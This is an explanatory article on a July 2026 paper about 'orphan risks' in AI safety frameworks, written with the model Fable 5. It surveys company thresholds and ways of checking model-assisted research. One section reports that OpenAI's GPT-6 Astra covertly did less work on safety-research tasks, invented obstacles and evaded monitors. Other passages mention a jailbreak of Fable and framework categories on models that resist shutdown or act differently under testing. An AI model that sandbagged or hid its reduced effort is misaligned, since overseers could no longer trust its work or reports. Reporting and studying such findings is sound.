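# The July 2026 paper on "orphan risks" in AI safety frameworks, written with Fable 5

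## Orphan risks, safety frameworks and Fable 5

In July 2026 a researcher published a paper on the documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle the dangers of their own models. It argues that the differences between these documents show which risks the companies put first and which they leave without an owner. The researcher wrote it as an experiment, using Fable 5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, as a research and writing partner.

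An orphan risk is one that can do real harm but that no one takes responsibility for managing, often because it is hard to measure or falls outside existing rules. The term is some years older than ChatGPT and comes from advice for people starting companies, which matters when someone applies it to AI.

### Where the term comes from

Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, directs the Risk Innovation Lab there. The lab's work began with a complaint that technology had changed faster than the methods for judging its risks. When the university's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO, 2015) announced a seminar on the subject, it called the existing tools "hopelessly outdated" in many cases. Maynard's alternative, risk innovation, starts from the idea of value. An article from the lab, published by the World Economic Forum (2016), draws on entrepreneurs' view that innovation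 creates something people value, and defines a risk as a threat to something people value.

That change of wording considerably broadens what counts as a risk. Conventional assessments deal mostly with health, the environment and money. Maynard and Scragg (2019), in *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces*, add dignity, identity, justice, privacy and autonomy, and ask who or what each risk threatens. Their example is the brain implant that Elon Musk and colleagues had just described. A company could get the surgery and the electronics right and still face a problem that no standard safety test would detect, because the people around its customers might come to see anyone with an implant as "other" and as a threat to social norms.

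The term "orphan risk" dates from about 2017. Arizona State University's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020) traces the idea to entrepreneurial students at the University of Michigan, who faced a confusing mass of social and political risks and had no tools for them. In 2017 the Arizona group launched a program for founders short of time and money, and came to use "orphan risks" for risks that are hard to quantify, easy to ignore and prone to "coming back to bite".

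Maynard and Scragg list eighteen orphan risks in three groups. One covers social and ethical factors, such as "social justice and equity", the risk that a product or business practice puts some part of society at a disadvantage. Another covers the unintended consequences of emerging technologies, such as "co-opted tech", where people use a product in ways that undermine what its makers intended. The third covers organizational and systemic issues, such as "geopolitics", the risk a business runs when it has no strategy for a shifting international landscape.

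In practice the method is a two-page worksheet, the Risk Innovation Planner, which Maynard (2023) reproduces among the slides of a talk in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. A founder lists three things of value to the company, and three each for its investors, its customers and the surrounding community. The founder then circles the orphan risks that threaten those things, picks two or three areas to work on, and chooses steps that can be finished within two to four weeks. The founder repeats the exercise after a quarter. One of the accompanying prompts, in Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020), is how changing rules and norms on personal data could affect the business. That question relates to six risks on the list: regulation, standards, reputation, privacy, social trends and loss of agency. These come from all three groups of risks, so a single concern can easily involve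 a lawyer, an engineer and a press officer, which is one way a risk can end up with nobody responsible for it.

### How an orphan risk differs from an unknown or a small one

An unknown risk is one that nobody has foreseen. NC State's *imaging unimaginable risks* describes a related problem, the "perfect storm", in which several routine breakdowns combine into a major failure. Its example is Boeing's 787, which had so many new features at once that it suffered seven major delays and then, after battery fires, was grounded for months. Most orphan risks are less mysterious. Arizona State University's *Risk Innovation Nexus* even calls some of them familiar, including risks to health, wealth and the environment. People inside a company could probably describe an orphan risk, but nobody there is responsible for dealing with it.

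One entry on the list, "black swan events" (events of very low probability and very high impact), is awkward because nobody can assign an owner to a particular surprise before it happens. But someone can own the general question of how fast the company could change course. Maynard and Scragg take roughly this approach, recommending close attention to agility where black swans appear on the map for brain implants.

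Calling a risk small requires an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For an orphan risk, nobody has made that estimate, or the available tools do not allow it, and people then treat the missing estimate as zero even though the harm may be large. Orphan risks also include effects that pass from one generation to the next.

Whether a risk is an orphan depends on the state of the tools and duties around it. The Planner's definition refers to risks with no agreed "tools, standards, or mitigations already in place". Maynard and Scragg leave cybersecurity off their list because the field has established ways of assessing and managing it, but they keep two related but less obvious risks, privacy and loss of agency. A risk can therefore stop being an orphan once somebody builds the tools and takes on the duty.

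### From start-ups to AI

Maynard applied the idea to AI in the December 2023 talk that the slides come from. ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* reports that he presented the same three groups as risks that go unaddressed because they are complex. One slide applies the worksheet to an imaginary AI company controlled by a non-profit and lists financial returns, equitable access and societal advancement among the things of value.

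The method is harder to transfer to large AI developers than the slide suggests. The original version gives a founder a selfish reason to care about other people's losses. Maynard and Scragg reason that if a product threatens a community's privacy, the community pushes back, trust falls and the product fails, so the company is harmed too. This is plausible for a start-up with one product and a few thousand users who can leave. It is much less certain for a very large AI developer, whose models may harm people who never bought anything from it and could not trace the harm back to it. In that case the worksheet gives the company little reason to act, which raises the question of who else should.

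The eighteen entries are also less precise than a numbered list suggests. They come from looking at the troubles of entrepreneurs, and Maynard and Scragg say that the list is incomplete and that matching risks to values is "necessarily subjective". That is fine for a workshop meant to get people thinking, but using the idea to judge published documents requires a rule for deciding whether a company has addressed a risk or only mentioned it.

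### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which severe risks from its AI models it tracks and what it will do about them. In a compliance framework, a company explains how it meets its legal duties to manage risk. Both deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

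To set a threshold, a company first describes a plausible path to catastrophic harm, such as a person with little training using a model to make a biological weapon. The threshold is what the model would have to be able to do for that path to work. The company then tests its models, typically before release and sometimes also during training and after release. The testers should try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. If the results come close to the threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some of these protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Others restrict what users can get the model to do. Nine of the twelve frameworks also give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

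In OpenAI's framework, for example, the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI does not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" threshold includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and such a model requires safeguards even during development.

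This machinery works best when a single model either can or cannot do a certain thing on the day of the test. Unfairness that builds up over millions of small decisions and a slow loss of people's control over their own affairs have no such obvious threshold. That alone could leave no one responsible for a risk, even if everyone acts in good faith. This is only a tendency, since a few companies do name discrimination in their frameworks. Still, the dangers that METR finds most often are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Two of the three have much in common with "co-opted tech", so the frameworks now seem to cover part of one former orphan risk. Cyberattack is also close to the subject that Maynard and Scragg left out because it already had tools of its own.

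### How the documents spread

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more have joined since, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

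Legislators then began to build on the companies' frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice spells out one way to meet them. The Code covers systemic risks, which in EU law are large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models. For each systemic risk a company identifies, the Code calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are a form of capability threshold. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code is formally voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate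 compliance with the Act.

So a policy that a company once wrote on its own terms now has a legal function. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, says new legislation increasingly treats them as a means of outside accountability. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve co-authors expect California's choices in applying its law to matter well beyond the state. This legal function complicates the search for orphan risks. A risk may be missing from a voluntary policy because the company did not think of it or did not care, but it may be missing from a compliance framework only because the law did not require the company to cover it.

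### Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, only to organizations it trusted. Kahn (2026), in *Fable and Mythos are back*, describes Fable as able to carry out long tasks autonomously, and early users found it especially strong at academic work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tested it before release. *Wharton Professor Tries Anthropic's Mythos AI, Calls It A Real Leap* reports that, with one prompt and one round of feedback, it produced the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. Fable also completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which resemble real remote jobs, to a professional standard. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* puts that at about double the next-best model's score.

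The public had the model for three days. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used its export authority to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to both models (X-Risk Daily, *US government orders Anthropic to shut down frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens among its users, so it suspended access for everyone. The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered. It let Fable search for weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models gave just as much help. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on June 30, and users regained access on July 1.

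Cyberattack, the danger that started the episode, was one of the best-covered in the industry, and Fable had safeguards meant for it. Customers abroad had a different problem, which was that a foreign government could suddenly order the removal of a tool they relied on. Kahn thinks the episode taught them that it may be unwise to depend on American models for anything essential. That risk would come under "geopolitics" on Maynard's list.

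*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) also uses the release of Fable and the government's response as an example. It argues that lists of AI risks look objective but result from human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that these choices affect who has to answer for which harm. The July paper has a similar thesis but starts from company documents rather than human rights.

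Anthropic brought out Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, so the model in the experiment is no longer the company's newest.

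## How the paper was written with Fable 5

Calling a model a research and writing partner leaves most of the division of labor unclear. It could mean that the researcher chose the question, read every framework and used Fable 5 to tidy the prose, or that Fable proposed the question, did the reading and drafted the text while the researcher approved or rejected the results. The description also leaves out how long the work took, which errors turned up and what the researcher checked by hand, and nobody can work these out from a finished text.

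Other researchers have relied on AI to very different degrees. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety, used Anthropic's Claude only "to assist with writing and editing". In *What if AI turns out to be really good at science?*, van der Maas, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes asking Claude for a computer simulation to test an explanation of a pattern in reading data. Claude pointed out that a mathematical approach might work, and he told it to go ahead. He didn't write a word of the resulting paper, and he has not submitted it because he no longer knows who its author is. In *On Being Undisciplinary*, Maynard (2026) lists among his own works a preprint that an AI model wrote, and stresses that he does not mean "co-written".

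A short account of such an experiment can be enough for readers to judge what the model did. For *A small experiment in academic writing*, Poy (2026) had AI models write two texts on a subject he knows well, the historiography of labor in Argentina. He names the model used for the first text (Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap one), prints the whole one-sentence prompt and says he changed only the font and layout. He found no glaring errors in that text, but he found it superficial and in places misleading, flaws that someone new to the subject would probably have missed.

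A reader can learn even less from a paper's polish. For *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia tried to get Claude to write an absurd paper that would look legitimate at first glance. Claude refused a few times, then gave in.

The time spent is worth reporting because it limits how much checking a person can have done. Wheeler reports in *Adventures in using AI to write papers* (2026) that he spent more than a day on only one of his AI-written papers, mostly because the computations ran for over ten hours and then failed. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, on One Useful Thing, Mollick reports from his own tests that Fable can work alone for up to a dozen hours on a multi-page specification. Checking takes longer. Comparing the eighteen orphan risks on Maynard and Scragg's list with the twelve published frameworks would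 require 216 judgments, or eighteen hours at five minutes each. Five minutes may be enough when a framework names the risk and one quotation settles the matter, but when the risk seems to be missing, somebody has to read the whole document.

People who took part in a piece of work can disagree about who did it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an expert at the University of Copenhagen disputed Anthropic's announcement that its AI had made a discovery in biology on its own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. A saved log of the sessions would help in such disputes by showing who first proposed an idea and what information the model had at the time.

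### Checking a claim against the dated original

Fable 5's weakness in research seems to be overconfidence. Loch (2026), in *Why Claude Fable 5 struggles with expert level research*, tested it on his own subjects, including the history of the British constitution, and found that it presented conjecture as established fact. Loch is only one historian, and Mollick had a much better experience. But this error is awkward in a comparison of policies, because a guess about what a company meant looks much like a report of what it wrote.

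A real quotation from the wrong version of a policy is harder to catch than an invented one, which can be caught by searching for a few of its words and finding nothing. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, so a paper published that month could quote either that version or the previous one. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites Meta's policy as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, version 2.1, of October 2026, which Meta previously called the Frontier AI Framework. Someone who looks up Meta's policy today may find a text that did not exist when the researcher and Fable were working. A quotation can also come from the wrong document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, as TensorFeed notes, and a model could easily confuse the two.

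Old versions of the frameworks are now easier to find because *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version from twelve developers, with each developer's own account of what it changed. The law helps less. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office. *Silent Revision* criticizes both regimes for accepting a snapshot of the revised document. Readers must compare the old and new texts to find what was removed.

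One example of a claim to check is that the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, does not cover manipulation, meaning the use of AI to deceive or steer people. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that Naver's framework covers loss of control and biological and chemical risks, but not manipulation, nuclear or radiological risks, or the automation of AI research. It prints the passages behind each of its 780 judgments, so readers can follow the reasoning.

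The reader would first search Naver's own text for a string of words from each quotation, and note the date and version. The next step is to search for related terms for manipulation, such as persuasion, deception, influence and disinformation. If Naver has also published the text in Korean, the reader should check that too, since a translator may have narrowed a term. The reader should then look at the quoted passage itself, where Naver's second category of risk is misusing AI systems to develop biochemical weapons "or otherwise use them against their original purpose". The sentence starts with "Our AI Safety Framework describes", so the reader should also check that it comes from the framework and not from a page introducing it.

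The check supports part of the claim, since the quoted passages do not mention manipulation by name. But a chatbot turned into a tool for fraud is surely being used against its original purpose, and that phrase is very close to "co-opted tech" on the list of orphan risks. It is therefore fair to report that Naver does not name manipulation in those passages, but saying that Naver "leaves manipulation without an owner" is an interpretation. A model drafting smooth prose can shift from the report to the interpretation within a sentence.

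Paraphrases need the same care. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) summarizes the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53 as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The summary is accurate but omits the statute's words "arising from a single incident", which matter a lot to anyone looking for slow, scattered harms.

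A researcher should write down what counts as covering a risk before reading the frameworks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, prints its own rules. A passage that connects AI only vaguely to a risk counts at the lowest signal level, but a passage that mentions AI and a generic risk without linking them does not count. Coders may include a category based on indirect support but may not add one that has no basis in the text. Under these rules, Naver's catch-all phrase might count as covering manipulation at the lowest level, though two careful coders could disagree. Under a stricter rule, it would not count. The number of orphan risks therefore depends partly on which rule is chosen, and if Fable chose it, the researcher should say so.

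### An Anthropic model reading Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which makes Fable, has a safety framework of its own, so a comparison of AI companies' frameworks would normally include it. Fable might be too lenient towards Anthropic, for example by accepting a vague sentence from Anthropic as covering a risk but rejecting a similar one from Meta. Anthropic may also have trained Fable to avoid flattering the company, which could make Fable too harsh.

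The list of risks could introduce a less visible bias. If Fable drew up the list and relied on the terms in Anthropic's policy, the other companies would seem to have gaps wherever they divide up the subject differently. The comparison would then favor Anthropic even if every judgment were correct.

Repeating the coding with another company's model would expose the first kind of bias. Both models need the same dated texts and the same written rules, and both fill in a coverage table, with risk categories as rows and frameworks as columns. The thing to compare is how far each model puts Anthropic ahead of the rest:

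bias = (Fable's count for Anthropic − Fable's average for the others) − (second model's count for Anthropic − second model's average for the others)

Suppose the list has twenty risks. Fable counts twelve as covered by Anthropic and an average of seven by the other companies, a lead of five. The second model counts nine and six, a lead of three. Fable's counts are higher for Anthropic and the others alike, which doesn't by itself show bias toward Anthropic. Comparing the two leads removes that general difference and leaves two extra risks credited to Anthropic. With only twenty risks, a difference of two could be chance, so the researcher would then read the passages behind the cells where the models disagree.

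Overall agreement between the models is a poor guide here, because most cells in such a table may well be empty. If each model marks 80% of the cells "not covered", they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Agreement on 90% of cells then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is respectable but much less impressive than the 90% figure suggests.

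A second model would be a better source if it came from a company with no framework in the table, since OpenAI's model could favor OpenAI. A researcher can also give Fable the passages with the companies' names removed or swapped, though Fable may still recognize a well-known policy, which weakens the test. A second model that works from Fable's list of risks inherits its flaws, so the researcher would have to ask that model, or a person, to draw up a list independently and see whether the same gaps appear.

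Fable's readings can also be compared with outside ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the more useful because its quotations let readers dispute a single cell. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel grades the companies. If Fable ranked the companies very differently from the panel, that would be a reason to check Fable's readings again, although a company's grade cannot show whether its framework covers a particular risk.

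### Weaker work on safety topics

A model may also do worse work because of the subject. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Mowshowitz (2026) covered the following week in *AI #194*. OpenAI's staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research, without disclosing that it was doing less. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no such gap.

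This evidence comes from another company's model writing code. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Reading published policies gives a model much less to object to. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that Fable skimped on the frameworks, but it is a good reason to test for this, since Fable's own report of its effort may be worthless.

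The test could copy OpenAI's design. A researcher would give Fable the same frameworks in two separate sessions, describing the task once as a study of gaps in AI safety and once as, say, a guide for corporate buyers. Each time, the researcher would ask for every passage that mentions a harm on a given list. Someone who had already marked those passages in two or three of the frameworks would then count how many Fable missed in each session.

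Missed passages would be especially damaging to a paper about orphan risks because they would exaggerate its main finding. If a model overlooks the paragraph in which a company deals with discrimination, the table gets an empty cell and the paper seems to have found another risk that nobody owns. Leniency toward Anthropic would hide gaps, but only in Anthropic's column. The empty cells are therefore the best place to start any checking by hand.

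### A proof and a policy reading

Researchers in mathematics and computer science already publish work done almost entirely by a model. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Whether such a method existed had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

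That division of labor is clear, and it works because a competent reader can check whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones without knowing who thought of it or why. If the model had been careless or had a stake in the answer, the proof would fail at a particular line. The three authors could therefore leave nearly all the invention to the model and still vouch for the result.

Readers can only partly check a paper on company policies. Anyone can confirm that a quotation is genuine or that a word does not occur in a document, but deciding whether a phrase like Naver's covers manipulation takes judgment, and honest readers can disagree after reading the same page. A slanted choice of categories also would not show up as an error on any particular line. With the same division of labor, readers therefore have to take more on trust in the July paper than in the spanning tree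 paper, even if Fable contributed less to it. Publishing a coverage table with a quotation, a version number and a date for every filled cell, and the search terms for every empty one, would remove much of the difference.

### Authorship and disclosure

Publishers broadly agree that an AI model cannot be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, explained in 2023 that a model cannot take responsibility for the work or declare whether it has a conflict of interest. The human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including the parts a model wrote, and must say which tool they used and how. Here, the researcher has to disclose that Fable's maker has a safety framework of its own, because Fable cannot declare this itself.

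Publishers differ on how much authors must disclose. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, asks authors to document their use of a language model in the methods section but exempts copy editing. *Science* adopted a stricter rule in 2023 that requires authors to give the tool, its version and the full prompt. The note in *The Conscience Fallacy* is typical of common practice. It names Claude and its maker and says the author "takes full responsibility for the article", but it doesn't include the version or prompts, or identify the passages Claude worked on. That is probably enough disclosure for help with wording. But when the model may have read the evidence, the prompts and coding rules are part of the method, and readers need them.

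Repositories, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, are also becoming stricter, but because of the volume of submissions. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* mentions that arXiv, the largest in physics and computer science, has stopped taking review papers without peer review because so many were AI-generated filler. The rule applies to its computer science section. It could cover a comparison of a dozen company policies if a moderator considers the paper a survey of existing documents rather than an original analysis of them.

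## Risks named in the companies' own safety frameworks

Anthropic's policy is now in version 3.4, its fifth version of 2026. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its framework, dated April 15, 2025. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 came out in September 2025, and researchers still used that version when they compared the three companies in July 2026. A company can drop a risk from its framework within months. METR listed cyberattack among the threats in Anthropic's policy in December 2025, but Anthropic left it out when it rewrote the policy two months later.

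### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, meaning harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred people in the world who know how to develop new weapons of this kind. The 2025 version also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which no longer have a threshold.

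Another threshold covers misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It applies when people rely heavily on a system and give it access to sensitive assets, and the system can act on its own and hide what it is doing. Such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's table lists this under "Capability or usage threshold", and a model can cross it without becoming more capable, because people have come to depend on it.

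Anthropic has had a lot of trouble with the remaining threshold, which covers automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

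In version 3.4 Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. So AI could be doing much of a company's research without crossing the threshold. The threshold is also hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

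When a model crosses the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of how its models behave, and a published Risk Report reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic also recommends measures for the whole industry, including security that would stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to these by itself.

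In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic says it may pause in other cases too, but its promise at this threshold depends partly on its competitors.

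### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds a capability to them only if its risk meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path to the harm and to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, so that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

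These criteria explain many of the gaps in the framework. Risks often become orphans because they are hard to measure, and OpenAI does not track a risk it cannot measure. The last criterion tends to exclude slow harms. If AI took over a large share of office work, the losses could easily reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and tests such as the Remote Labor Index already measure how much paid work a model can do. But job losses would probably build up over years, and governments could soften them with benefits and retraining, so the risk would probably not meet the criterion. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, so one company's reasons for leaving out a risk can become another's.

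OpenAI also has five "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Four concern models that act on their own for long periods, copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their safeguards, or behave differently in safety tests than in real use. The fifth covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI used to track. It moved them to this list partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Few people would call the nuclear risk small, so a demotion is poor evidence that a company has stopped worrying about a harm.

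In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. As in biology, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until safeguards are adequate. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

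OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company decided, based on preliminary evidence, that its Astra model might have reached that level. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and put its largest planned training run on hold. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. An incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face was another reason for slowing down. Some training of Astra continued in places that met the stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical.

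People at OpenAI had to stop work for two weeks because of a line in a document. There is no similar line for any risk outside the Tracked Categories.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and, like other companies, derives them from foreseeable paths to severe harm. METR lists five categories in version 3.0 of the company's framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; and misalignment.

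In a typical example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company then has to protect the model's weights and restrict what users can do with it. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies that set conditions for stopping both release and development if such measures are not ready.

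Meta's framework, as METR described it in December 2025, was narrower, covering only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. Meta has since revised that framework. xAI groups its risks under malicious use and loss of control, and relies much more than most companies on scores in standard tests. METR does not list automated AI research as a category for either company.

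### What the three main frameworks cover

In the table below, "covered" means that the company sets a threshold for the harm and says what it will do when a model reaches it. "Partly covered" means that the current text links AI models to the harm, or to one form of it, and includes a weaker step such as research, testing or reporting. If the company names a harm only to assign it to another policy, the entry is "not covered". The Google DeepMind column is based on METR's list of categories and its quotations, so the framework may still briefly mention a harm marked "no category".

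| Risk category | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberattack | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control | Covered | Partly covered (mostly as research) | Covered |
| Manipulation | Partly covered (by the model itself) | Not covered (assigned to other policies) | Covered |
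| Discrimination | Not covered | Not covered | No category |
| Privacy | Not covered | Not covered | No category |
| Emotional dependence | Not covered | Not covered | No category |
| Job loss | Not covered | Not covered | No category |
| Concentration of power | Partly covered (global balance of power) | Not covered | No category |

Several of these entries are debatable. OpenAI connects its self-improvement category to human control of AI, and it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High in any Tracked Category. But the self-improvement threshold measures the speed of research, and OpenAI puts the abilities that would let a model escape control in its Research Categories. "Partly covered" seems fair, though a generous reader might rate the coverage higher.

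Anthropic gets partial credit on concentration of power because its automated research threshold applies to fields where fast progress could rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". It also recommends that the industry adopt controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Neither passage covers the possibility that a few companies slowly gain lasting economic and political power by selling AI lawfully.

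Keyword searches are an unreliable way to tell which risks the frameworks cover. Anthropic's policy mentions privacy as a reason for redacting parts of a Risk Report, and OpenAI mentions bias and emotional well-being as subjects it studies outside the framework. A model filling in the table from keywords could wrongly mark all three as covered.

The rows for discrimination, privacy, emotional dependence and job loss are empty. This fits the July paper's argument, but the companies could reply that they never meant these documents to cover everything. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. OpenAI says its wider safety work also addresses harms below its severity bar. An empty row therefore shows only that a risk has no threshold in these three frameworks. A researcher would have to check the companies' other policies to show that nobody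 is responsible for it.

A company may be managing a risk even if its cell in the table is empty. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, but it released Fable 5 with safeguards against cyberattacks, so someone there was clearly responsible for the risk.

Emotional dependence lacks a threshold, but a company could write one. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI already depends on how heavily people rely on a system. A company could treat emotional dependence in a similar way, for instance by requiring a review once a certain share of users spend several hours a day talking to a chatbot or report distress when they lose access. People could dispute the numbers, as they could dispute the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Other companies' frameworks also include everyday harms. According to METR, the framework of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, lists illegal discriminatory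 outcomes, and that of NVIDIA, the chipmaker, lists large-scale unlawful discrimination.

### Manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the revision downgraded and excluded key areas of risk.

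OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which focus on severe harm, and because many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, and on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI helps run C2PA, a group that develops ways to label where media came from, and it supports state legislation on such labels.

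The appeal to society is only partly convincing. A label on AI-generated content can help someone spot a faked video, but it does very little when a chatbot changes a person's mind over weeks of conversation, because that person already knows a machine wrote the text.

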